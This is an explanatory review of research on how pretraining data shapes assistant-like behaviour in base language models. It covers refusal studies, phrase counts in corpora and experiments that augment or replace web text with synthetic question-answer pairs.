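The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens and occurs 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion. These counts are a poor guide to the amount of chatbot text, because a recipe generated with ChatGPT and posted on a blog usually lacks the phrase, while a news story that quotes a chatbot may well contain it. The share of chatbot-written text in Dolma could be far higher than the counts suggest.

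Šekrst also counted phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". Dolma contains 1,415 of them and the Pile contains 138, but Dolma is almost seven times as large, so the phrases are only about 1.5 times as common per token in Dolma. People were already writing about talking machines before ChatGPT, and a model could learn to portray one from such text.

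### Refusals before tuning

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many people assume that only safety tuning teaches this behaviour. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They put each request in a chat-style format and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

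Many of the Qwen and Gemma refusals read like those of a chat model, which could mean that the models copied ChatGPT replies in their pretraining data. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predate ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. It did so in short, blunt sentences, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Chatbot text therefore isn't necessary for refusals, though it may have shaped their style. The difference in style could also simply be because LLaMA 1 was a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction.

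Kissane and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. They calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activity of the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In these two models, chat tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing the direction did not work in the LLaMA 1 base model, so tuning may have changed more there.

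The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. A comment below the post reports a test of Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile. Given only the headings "User" and "Assistant", the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When the tester added a description of an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though some of the refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The Pile doesn't contain the phrase "as an AI language model", so the refusals must draw on other text. Human assistants also turn down improper requests, and "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" are common English phrases.

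### A helpful character in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a broader assistant character. They had tuned models play 275 roles, including a jester, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the average internal activity for each. They then calculated

assistant axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the other roles.

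To find out what this direction does before tuning, they derived it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They had the base models continue phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each phrase at each steering strength.

Steering the models towards the assistant end made them mention more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer spiritual ones. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character builds mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

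This shows that the direction already has a related meaning in a base model, but not that a base model plays a helpful character without steering. Lu and colleagues also report that the main dimensions along which characters differ are nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. But they measured the base model's activity while it processed role-play written by the tuned model, so this is evidence that the base model can distinguish characters, not that it would play any of them on its own.

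### Instruction data in "base" models

The Qwen models show why it is risky to attribute everything a base model does to web text. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state that they included "high-quality instruction data" in pretraining because earlier research found that this improves performance on tasks with few or no examples. They removed any instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with the benchmark tests they reported. This filter guards against leaked test questions, but it doesn't stop the model from learning a general habit of following instructions.

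*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice for Qwen2, "similar to previous Qwen models", partly to improve instruction following. The Qwen team also used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Neither report gives the amount of instruction data used. Qwen 1.5, which Kissane and colleagues tested, came between these two generations, so its pretraining very probably also included instruction data. It handled Qwen's chat template without difficulty, while the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers altered its template.

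Later Qwen corpora contain still more model-written text. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes synthetic pretraining data generated by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers used Qwen2.5 to refine text extracted from PDF-like documents, which yielded trillions of tokens. Refining a document may make its wording more like an assistant's, even if it adds no instructions.

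When a base model with an unpublished corpus refuses a request, the refusal could come from human writing, from chatbot replies on the web or from instruction data that the developer added. Filtering could also contribute. Commenters on the refusal study pointed out that Google had removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's corpus, which may have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Researchers cannot determine which of these causes is responsible from the model's replies alone. Pythia and LLaMA 1 provide better evidence about human-written text, and researchers can study OLMo 2 more closely because its developers published its checkpoints and training stages.

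### One phrase over four trillion tokens

Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the standard chatbot disclaimer from the web during pretraining. To test this, she gave the 1-billion-parameter model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" at 24 checkpoints spread over four trillion tokens. At each checkpoint she compared the probabilities of six possible next words: feelings, emotions, opinions, access, hands and data. The probabilities below are shares of the total for these six words.

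| Stage | "feelings" | "access" |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 billion tokens | 2.0% | 60.6% |
| After 147 billion tokens | 0.6% | 94.9% |
| After 4 trillion tokens | 0.13% | 96.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.6% | 24.2% |

Contrary to the prediction, the share for "feelings" never rose above about 2% after the first billion tokens, and it stayed low at eight further checkpoints from a second stage of pretraining. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue then multiplied it by roughly 200.

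Šekrst attributes the low base value to ordinary English, in which people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". Results from Pythia-410M support this explanation. The model was trained on the Pile, where the AI phrase never occurs, and it gave "access" a probability of 94% and "feelings" 0.5%. But chatbots also say "I don't have access", for instance to current news, and the tuning dialogues contain that phrase about four times as often as "I don't have feelings". A low probability for "feelings" is therefore weak evidence that a base model hasn't learned how chatbots talk.

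The rise after tuning is probably due more to how densely "as an AI language model" appears in the tuning data than to the number of examples. If the phrase was as common in OLMo 2's pretraining data as in Dolma, it appeared about 1,100 times in four trillion tokens. It appears about 1,700 times in the tuning dialogues, but that collection is some 6,000 times smaller, and the phrase occurs in the assistant's own turns. The estimate is rough because Dolma v1.7 is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining mixture.

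### Portraying an assistant and being one by default

Šekrst's samples of free text show more clearly what the base model had learned. She put ten questions and statements about inner life, such as "Are you conscious?", into five kinds of prompt and collected 1,250 continuations at each checkpoint. After one billion training tokens, none of OLMo 2's continuations were written in the first person as an AI. By 147 billion tokens some were, and from then on the count stayed between 6 and 45 per checkpoint without growing further.

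Across all the base checkpoints, there were 765 first-person statements by an AI, 74% of them in response to a prompt about a chatbot in a story. About 7% of the story continuations contained such a statement, compared with 0.8% when the prompt was a question marked "Q:" followed by "A:". Pythia-410M produced only 62 such statements in 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. The newer corpus may therefore have taught OLMo 2 to portray a talking machine, although the two models also differ in size.

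The mixture of document types described in the first section can explain both these results and the refusals. A base model may predict an assistant's replies well within a document about an assistant, yet give such documents a low probability when the prompt is only a question. The story prompt, a chat-style heading and a description of a polite AI all make such documents more likely. Tuning makes the assistant's reply likely without any such hint in the user's words.

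Even after fine-tuning, how often the model speaks as an AI depends largely on the format. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 spoke as an AI in 31.1% of continuations with its chat template, compared with 1.8% for the final base model. When Šekrst removed the template and gave the tuned model the same raw text as the base model, the rate dropped to 7.1%. The increase in the probability of "feelings" does not depend on the template, since she measured it on raw text at every stage.

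Speaking as an AI is also a narrower habit than answering questions. A model can give a good tiramisu recipe without saying that it is an AI, and a base model can answer a question in the voice of a human expert. So the flat curve doesn't contradict the evidence that pretraining teaches models to match responses to instructions. Šekrst never gave the base model a chat template, so we can't tell from her study how often that format alone would have made it speak as an AI assistant.

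## Experiments that add questions and answers to web text

Published base models differ in too many ways for their replies to show which training documents led them to answer questions. A more direct method is to train models from scratch on the same web pages, with questions and answers added to one version of the corpus. The added pairs usually raise scores on tests in question form. They help much less on tests of plausible text continuation, and sometimes lower those scores. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain comes from learning more from the pages and how much from familiarity with the test format.

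### How Instruction Pre-Training writes its pairs

Cheng and colleagues first built a synthesizer, a model that reads a text and writes tasks about it, with answers. They tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on datasets where every task comes with a passage, such as reading comprehension exercises, so that it learned to produce the tasks and answers from the passage. On datasets left out of the tuning, the synthesizer's answers scored 55.2 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 29.2 for the original Mistral-7B.

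The synthesizer writes about five question-answer pairs for each web page, each about 52 tokens long. In a second round, the researchers give it a page from the first round with its pairs, followed by a new page. It tends to continue the pattern, for instance by writing more multiple-choice questions. The researchers join both pages and their pairs into one training document, which resembles a prompt with worked examples and has many of the parallel structures that help models pick up a task from examples.

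For pretraining, Cheng and colleagues took 200 million texts, about 100 billion tokens, from RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus. They added 200 million question-and-answer pairs, about 10 billion tokens, to one fifth of the texts and left the rest unchanged. They also mixed in the data used to tune the synthesizer, 0.2 billion tokens repeated four times. They computed the loss on all tokens, as in ordinary pretraining.

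### Results with and without the pairs

Cheng and colleagues trained three 500-million-parameter models on equal numbers of tokens: one on only raw pages, one on raw pages mixed with the synthesizer's tuning data, and one on the full augmented corpus. They omitted the mixed version at 1.3 billion parameters, so the results at that size cannot show how much of the gain came from the tuning data alone.

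| Test | 500M, raw | 500M, mixed | 500M, augmented | 1.3B, raw | 1.3B, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 50.3 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| BoolQ | 57.5 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| SocialIQA | 44.6 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 33.4 |
| MMLU | 25.4 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
| WinoGrande | 53.8 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
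| PIQA | 71.1 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| HellaSwag | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 |

The augmented corpus raised the average score on the nine tests from 45.1 to 46.6 at the smaller size and from 48.6 to 49.7 at the larger. Both gains are modest, and the one at the smaller size depends partly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A model's score on such a test can change a lot just because it starts answering "yes" or "no" more often.

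The gains are also mostly on the first six tests in the table, which are in question-and-answer form. In those tests, five solved examples came before each question. The last three tests are closer to ordinary text prediction and included no examples. At 500 million parameters, the augmented corpus added just over 2 points on average to the question-and-answer tests and nothing to the other three. At 1.3 billion, it added about 1.5 points to the question-and-answer tests and 0.3 to the others.

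The synthesizer's tuning data made up less than 1% of the mixed model's training text, yet produced more than half of the full gain on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and most of the gain on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model much science, but it may well have taught it how questions and answers go together. However, the same data lowered the BoolQ score by almost 11 points.

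Cheng and colleagues also note that their 500-million-parameter model came close to Pythia-1B, which has twice as many parameters and trained on three times as many tokens. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the added pairs, because the models also differ in architecture and web text. Even the version trained on raw pages matched BLOOM-1.1B, another older model that trained on 341 billion tokens.

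### Faster learning in later tuning

At 500 million parameters, pretraining on the augmented corpus gave no benefit on the multiple-choice test MMLU before instruction tuning. Both models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. When Cheng and colleagues instruction-tuned both models on the same data, the one pretrained on the augmented corpus soon overtook the other and kept improving as tuning continued.

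They suggest that the transition to tuning was smoother because the pretraining tasks resembled the tuning tasks. One reason for the resemblance is that they took templates for the pretraining pairs from the FLAN collection and then tuned on the same collection, so the augmented model had already seen some of the wording. The advantage might be smaller with other tuning data.

### Continued pretraining in medicine and finance

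Cheng and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama3-8B on biomedical abstracts and on financial news. Here they added question-answer pairs to every document, in three rounds, and mixed in general instruction data. The comparison run used the same instruction data with the raw documents. The table gives average scores over five tests in each field.

| Model or training data | Biomedicine | Finance |
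|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| Raw documents and general instructions | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| Documents with pairs from one round, and general instructions | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| Documents with pairs from three rounds, and general instructions | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama3-70B, no further training | 63.9 | 71.9 |

Adding question-answer pairs to the documents raised scores by almost 3 points over raw documents in both biomedicine and finance. But a model trained on general instructions, with no biomedical or financial documents, did as well as the raw-document model in biomedicine and better in finance, so the general instructions account for most of the improvement over the original Llama3-8B. This model also beat the much larger Llama3-70B in finance.

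Pairs written in a single round added nothing to the effect of the general instructions. Results improved only when several documents and their pairs followed one another in the same pattern. Both versions draw on the same kind of source text, so the difference probably comes more from practice at following worked examples than from medical or financial facts. Cheng and colleagues likewise attribute it to better performance when prompted.

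Almost nine tenths of the net finance gain over the five tests also comes from one test, ConvFinQA, which asks questions about financial reports. Its score rose from 62.9 to 74.6. Cheng and colleagues list ConvFinQA among the datasets used to tune the synthesizer, along with PubMedQA, one of the biomedical tests. The synthesizer could therefore have written training questions in the style of both tests. The biomedical gain is broader, since all five scores rose, including those on the four tests not on the list. On questions from US medical licensing exams, though, the model trained with pairs scored 38.0, below the original Llama3-8B's 40.6.

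### How accurate the answers are

Cheng and colleagues sampled 500 augmented texts and had GPT-4 check the answers against the source text. It judged 77.5% of answers accurate in the general corpus, 86.2% in biomedicine and 69.8% in finance. Human evaluators gave similar figures of 75.5%, 81.0% and 73.5%. If the general sample is representative, 45 to 49 million of the 200 million pairs have wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may mislead the model.

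Their printed examples show how a definite answer can replace doubt. One page is an audiobook review by a listener who disliked the narrator but says they finished the book. The synthesizer generates a question about why the reviewer did not finish it and selects the answer that they did not like the narrator. In another example, a news story calls it "unclear" whether competition from other films caused the poor opening of Pixar's *Lightyear*. The synthesized question asks for the author's explanation, and the answer is that the film "had tough box office competition".

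The format does not require such mistakes. In one exercise from the synthesizer's tuning data, a pupil describes the school's clubs, and the question is whether the pupil and their friends are smart. The reference answer is "unknown". Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the synthesizer produced answers like this.

The researchers checked whether the synthesizer had copied test questions into the corpus. String matching found only one new case for ARC-Challenge and two for MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions. Leaked questions therefore cannot explain the gains, but string matching does not detect questions that merely share a test's style.

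### Questions compared with other ways of rewriting

Rewriting a web page as questions and answers adds questions and also restates the content in clearer language. Two well-known methods help to separate these effects. WRAP uses a language model to restate web pages in other styles, such as that of Wikipedia. For its Nemotron-CC corpus, NVIDIA applied several prompts to web text, including one called Diverse QA. This prompt asks for up to eight questions about a page, including yes-or-no, open-ended, multiple-choice and comparison questions, each with "the correct answers". It does not ask for questions that the page does not answer. Both methods are now common points of comparison, including for FineInstructions, a corpus discussed in the next section.

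Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared these and other prompts under the same conditions. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens came from original pages in the best-rated part of FineWeb, an open web corpus, and half from versions of such pages rewritten by a small model, Gemma 3 1B. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, with three solved examples before each question.

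| Training data | Includes questions and answers? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated FineWeb pages only | Only those on the original pages | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style passages | No | 11.81 |
| Summaries | No | 13.01 |
| Lists of facts | No | 13.11 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | No | 13.14 |
| Condensed versions | No | 13.17 |
| DCLM, a strong web corpus, only | Only those on the original pages | 13.77 |
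| Tutorials | Not requested | 14.30 |
| FAQ pages | Yes | 14.45 |
| Diverse QA | Yes | 14.58 |
| Tables, each followed by one question and answer | Yes | 14.83 |
| Maths problems with worked solutions | Yes | 15.31 |

Wikipedia-style paraphrase added 1.3 points over FineWeb pages alone, and Diverse QA added 2.8. About half of the benefit of Diverse QA may therefore come from clearer or more varied wording, which a model can supply without writing any questions. Tutorials, FAQ pages and Diverse QA scored too close together to rank reliably, since repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points. Step-by-step explanations seem roughly as useful as sets of questions.

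Keeping some original pages in the training text improved the results. A model trained only on rewritten FAQ pages scored 13.12, compared with 14.45 when half of its training text was original pages. The improvement came mainly from tests of everyday language understanding.

Niklaus and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used SmolLM2 1.7B, their most successful generator. Table-format data raised the score on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM, and FAQ pages raised the ARC score by 7.9. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, table-format data scored lower than DCLM, 7.66 to 9.25. The researchers warn against confusing better pretraining data in general with "benchmark-format alignment", or resemblance to the tests' layout.

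In their experiments, larger generators mostly did not produce better training data, even though they can add more facts to their answers. This bears on whether the gains come from those added facts. With the maths prompt, data from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.31, and data from the 27-billion-parameter version led to 14.76. Across trained models of four sizes, up to 6.2 billion parameters, generators above 1 billion had no consistent advantage. For most of the other prompts, a 12-billion-parameter generator was no more useful than the 1-billion-parameter one.

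SmolLM2's data produced a better model than Qwen3's, even though its solutions were less complete. In a sample of 1,000 maths texts from each generator, all of Qwen3's included a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to variety, because Qwen3 began 115 of its texts with identical wording and SmolLM2 used no opening more than three times. Benchmark averages can therefore rise on data with many incomplete solutions, so they are a poor guide to the quality of individual answers.

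### Which abilities improve

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives a clearer picture of what questions add by comparing them with faithful paraphrases. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite web pages, with rewards for writing clearly and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. They then trained 400-million-parameter models on original pages alone, originals with RePro's paraphrases, or originals with Diverse QA pairs. In the table, a score of 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy.

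| Type of test | Originals only | With Diverse QA | With RePro paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 3.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 20.1 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 23.6 | 24.1 | 28.5 |
| Language understanding | 27.1 | 26.5 | 27.8 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 14.5 | 15.7 | 19.4 |
| All 22 tests | 19.0 | 20.8 | 21.7 |

Diverse QA did best on reading comprehension and world knowledge, the areas whose tests most resemble it. RePro did better on the other three areas and on the overall average. The comparison is not quite even, because the Diverse QA pairs came only from the high-quality pages, while RePro could use a pool about ten times as large. When Yu and Xiong kept RePro from rewriting the high-quality pages, its overall score fell to 21.1, and its lead over Diverse QA almost disappeared.

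They suspect that much of the gain from Diverse QA came from knowledge in the generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the method does not restrict it to information on the page. That could explain the rise in world knowledge. It is a less natural explanation for the gain in reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer. Practice with passages followed by questions seems more likely to have helped there.

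In the same experiments, WRAP's Wikipedia-style paraphrases slightly helped a 400-million-parameter model but lowered the overall score of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 35.4 to 34.0. Yu and Xiong think such paraphrases lose some of the variety of the original pages, and this matters more for larger models. So changing the style does not reliably help, and the effect of questions may also depend on what the rewriting leaves out.

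### Adding questions when text is scarce

Another experiment holds the underlying documents fixed. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), the same researchers gave a 400-million-parameter model only 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the amount usually considered ideal for its size. The simplest way to keep training is to repeat this text until the model stops improving. Their method, SynPro, also trains the model on new versions of it.

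SynPro creates the new versions by rephrasing a page or by reformatting it as a task, often a question with an answer. For example, a sentence about where the Delphi method was developed becomes "What is the origin of the Delphi method?", followed by the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the generators for writing well, staying faithful to the page, and producing text that the current model can still learn from.

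Yu and Xiong measure success by how far a method closes the gap between repeating the old pages and training on plenty of new ones:

recovery = (method's score − score from repetition) / (score from new pages − score from repetition)

| Training data | Recovery | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pages | 0% | 33.6 | 79.2 | 35.2 |
| Pages and rephrasings | 29% | 34.2 | 80.7 | 38.3 |
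| Pages and reformatted tasks | 41% | 37.6 | 82.7 | 35.2 |
| Pages and both | 79% | 38.8 | 85.4 | 38.7 |
| New pages | 100% | 36.9 | 85.1 | 43.0 |

Reformatting alone raised scores on CommonsenseQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, but had no effect on HellaSwag scores. Rephrasing alone improved the prediction of ordinary continuations but helped much less with questions. Using both recovered more than the sum of their separate effects, so they evidently teach the model somewhat different things.

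The generator also had to be trained to stay faithful to the page. Before reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter model produced a relevant question with a correct, supported answer only 34.8% of the time, and 57.0% of its outputs had wrong or unsupported answers. After training, 96.1% of outputs were faithful. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that judged faithfulness had also supplied the reward. In a separate check, names in the generator's text also matched those in the source more often after training.

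When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, recovery dropped from 79% to 39%. The untrained generator reached 44% with a Nemotron-CC prompt. Unsupported answers therefore seem to reduce recovery in this setting, although both 39% and 44% were still well above the figures for repetition.

### Better-learned knowledge or familiarity with tests

Some evidence supports each explanation. A model can easily miss a fact that appears once in a long web page, and a question that isolates the fact gives the model another chance to learn it. SynPro's gain on science questions fits this account, since the pairs came from pages the model had already seen many times. Yu and Xiong also report gains on held-out text and on further tests of text continuation, which familiarity with questions alone would not easily produce.

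The larger models, however, also show signs of having learned the form of the tests. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro used 2.2 billion tokens of original text, while the comparison model trained on 56.8 billion different tokens. The comparison model's training text must have contained many more facts, yet that model scored only 40.6 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 45.9 for SynPro. On HellaSwag, the comparison model scored higher, with 52.6 to SynPro's 49.2.

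SynPro's reward for useful text may add to this effect. Yu and Xiong estimate a text's usefulness by measuring how much easier it becomes to predict after the model trains briefly on FLAN's instruction tasks, so the reward is likely to favour text that resembles those tasks. Removing the reward lowered recovery from 79% to 52%.

A more direct test would ask for the same fact in two ways. After training on the Delphi pair, for example, a model could answer the question and complete the sentence "The Delphi method was developed in". If the added questions improved both, the model would have learned the fact better. If they improved only its answer to the question, it would mainly have learned to retrieve facts when asked a question. The benchmark averages above combine the two effects, and the second seems to account for a substantial part of the gains on question-and-answer tests.

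Familiarity with questions has some value because people ask language models questions. But Cheng and colleagues used tests that supply the possible answers, so their results are good evidence that added question-answer pairs strengthen the link between questions and answers, and weaker evidence that a base model will answer an open-ended request on its own.

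## Experiments that replace web text with instructions and answers

Adding question-answer pairs to a corpus leaves most of it as ordinary web text, from which a model can still learn that a request may be followed by something other than an answer. Two recent projects, FineInstructions and SYNTH, removed that text. FineInstructions converts web pages into requests with answers and trains only on those, and SYNTH does something similar with about 59,000 Wikipedia articles. In both corpora a reply follows every request, so a model that learned this pattern perfectly would always reply. It is harder to predict whether the replies will be better than those of a model trained on the original pages, and which abilities the model will lose without the web text.

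### Templates from real requests

For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) wanted training requests that resemble those of real users, so they collected about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources, including chats with language models, search-engine questions, and posts on Stack Exchange and Reddit. They filtered out harmful queries and those that overlapped with common benchmarks.

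A small model then turned the queries into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. One template, for example, asks for free apps that convert a file from one format to another, with a blank for each format. The small model had learned to do this from about 50,000 examples written by Llama-3.3 70B, a much larger model. For each template, the small model also described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the request.

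The next step finds templates that suit each web page. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that related texts get similar lists. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned one to give a page and the descriptions of templates answerable from it similar lists. A template is a candidate if its similarity to the page exceeds 0.865, a threshold they chose by hand. Their program then picks among the candidates at random, with weights that keep the mix of simple and complex requests close to that in real chats.

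A single embedding of a long page tends to blur its topics together. Patel and colleagues therefore added "Gaussian pooling", which makes five further embeddings, each concentrated on one part of the page. For a page of T tokens, embedding k has its centre at

cₖ = k × T / 6, for k = 1 to 5,

and it is a weighted average of the embeddings of the individual tokens, where the token at position t has a weight proportional to

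exp(−½ × ((t − cₖ) / (0.05 × T))²).

On a page of 1,200 tokens, five embeddings are centred on tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, with about 95% of each embedding's weight within 120 tokens of its centre. These and an embedding of the whole page give six embeddings that can each be used to find a template. The method works as intended, since the position of the embedding correlates at 0.99 with the position of the answer in the page. Most answers come from text between 19% and 71% of the way through the page, so openings and endings contribute less.

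### From an article on medical notes to a training example

One page in the corpus is a 2011 article for family doctors on what a medical note should contain. It says that notes often fail to explain a diagnosis and cites a study in which medical students charted only 4% of standardized encounters accurately. The search matched the article with a template for requesting guidelines on writing a particular type of document for a particular type of reader.

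A model with 3 billion parameters fills in the template's blanks and selects the answer from the page. Here it produced a request for guidelines on writing a medical note that a physician will review. The answer begins with a short new sentence, "To write a medical note, consider the following guidelines", and continues with the article's own words on documenting a confirmed diagnosis. At least 80% of an answer must come directly from the page. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last words of a long excerpt, and a program copies the rest. The model can produce nothing if the template does not fit the page.

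A separate judge model then scores each pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (a direct answer without padding), and Patel and colleagues keep pairs that score 4 or 5. They also limit the total length of a page's pairs to the length of the page in tokens, which leaves about three pairs per page on average. The training text presents each pair under the headings "Instruction:" and "Answer:" and leaves out the article. This pair omits the study of medical students, although another pair from the same article could include it.

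An answer copied from its source can still be a poor one. In an email exchange on another page, one person warns that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease, and another replies that her dentist found no sign of it. The pipeline turned this into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer that repeats the warning, spelling mistakes included. The claim may be right, but the answer covers only teeth and gums and presents one person's remark as general medical information. Training on the original exchange would at least expose a model to who made the claim and how someone responded.

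The pipeline produced about 1.08 billion requests from the larger of two web collections. It used 4.3 million templates, compared with hundreds or thousands in earlier instruction collections, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the requests. About half of the requests still use templates from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions that supplied only about a seventh of the original queries. Stack Exchange supplied nearly half of the queries but at most 1% of the final requests. An automatic classifier labeled only 6.4% of the requests as tasks, such as writing a critique, and the rest as requests for information. Only 0.58% concern mathematics and 0.25% code. A model trained on this corpus therefore gets much more practice at answering search questions than at the other work people give to an assistant.

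### Results at equal token counts

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of two web collections, keeping the number of tokens equal across versions. One collection is the 23 billion tokens that Cheng and colleagues released with Instruction Pre-Training, used for four epochs. The other is 300 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, used for one epoch.

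The experiments used three tests. MixEval draws its questions from many academic benchmarks, and a judge model compares each reply with a reference answer. MT-Bench-101 contains open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, and a judge scores the replies out of 10. The third test is AlpacaEval, with a correction for reply length. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons that the FineInstructions model won against the model in that row.

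| Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23B-token collection** | | | | |
| Original pages | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | – |
| **300B-token collection** | | | | |
| Original pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| WRAP paraphrases | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
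| Nemotron-CC, Diverse QA only | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC, all prompts | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions did best on every measure in both collections. The Diverse QA model came second on MixEval, but it lost to FineInstructions more often than the model trained on original pages did. Training on exam-like questions apparently improved its exam answers but made its replies to everyday requests worse.

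Patel and colleagues suspect that the FineInstructions requests worked better because they are more varied. But each request also stands alone, as a user's would, while the pairs in Instruction Pre-Training and Diverse QA follow the page they are about. Some of those pairs, such as "What club does Helen like?", make no sense without the page. No run placed the page before requests made from the FineInstructions templates, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

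The judge model contributed little to the MixEval scores. Without it, FineInstructions scored 30.1 on the smaller collection and 33.3 on the larger. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on filtered pairs beat the one trained on unfiltered pairs in 61.4% of comparisons for the larger collection but only 46.5% for the smaller.

Patel and colleagues checked the replies by hand and found few degenerate ones from any of the models, so even those trained on original pages usually gave replies that a judge could grade. They had given these models the test questions under the same "Instruction:" and "Answer:" headings, which can make an answer more likely even without tuning. The comparison is therefore more about the quality of the answers than about whether the models answer at all.

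### Recalling facts and choosing options

The scores on MixEval's largest component tests complicate Patel and colleagues' interpretation of their results as evidence that models absorb knowledge more efficiently from requests and answers.

| Component test | Questions | 23B, original pages | 23B, FineInstructions | 300B, original pages | 300B, FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,328 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
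| MMLU | 681 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| DROP | 473 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | 308 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 37.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 202 | 30.7 | 48.0 | 22.8 | 39.1 |

TriviaQA's factual questions come without answer options or a passage, so they are the most direct test of recall here. On the larger collection, FineInstructions scored only half a point higher than the original pages, and Diverse QA did better than both, at 23.0. More than 60% of the overall MixEval gain on that collection came from MMLU, where the model chooses from listed options, and DROP, where a passage supplies the facts.

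The MMLU score also did not rise with the amount of text. FineInstructions reached 47.0 with the smaller collection and 45.2 with the larger, although the larger contains about 13 times as many distinct tokens. If the gain came mainly from learning more facts, the larger collection should have helped. A model trained only on requests and answers may instead be better at using the question and options it is given. The rise on TriviaQA with the smaller collection, from 3.2 to 13.2, is consistent with better recall, but it could also mean that the model trained on original pages often failed to give a direct answer.

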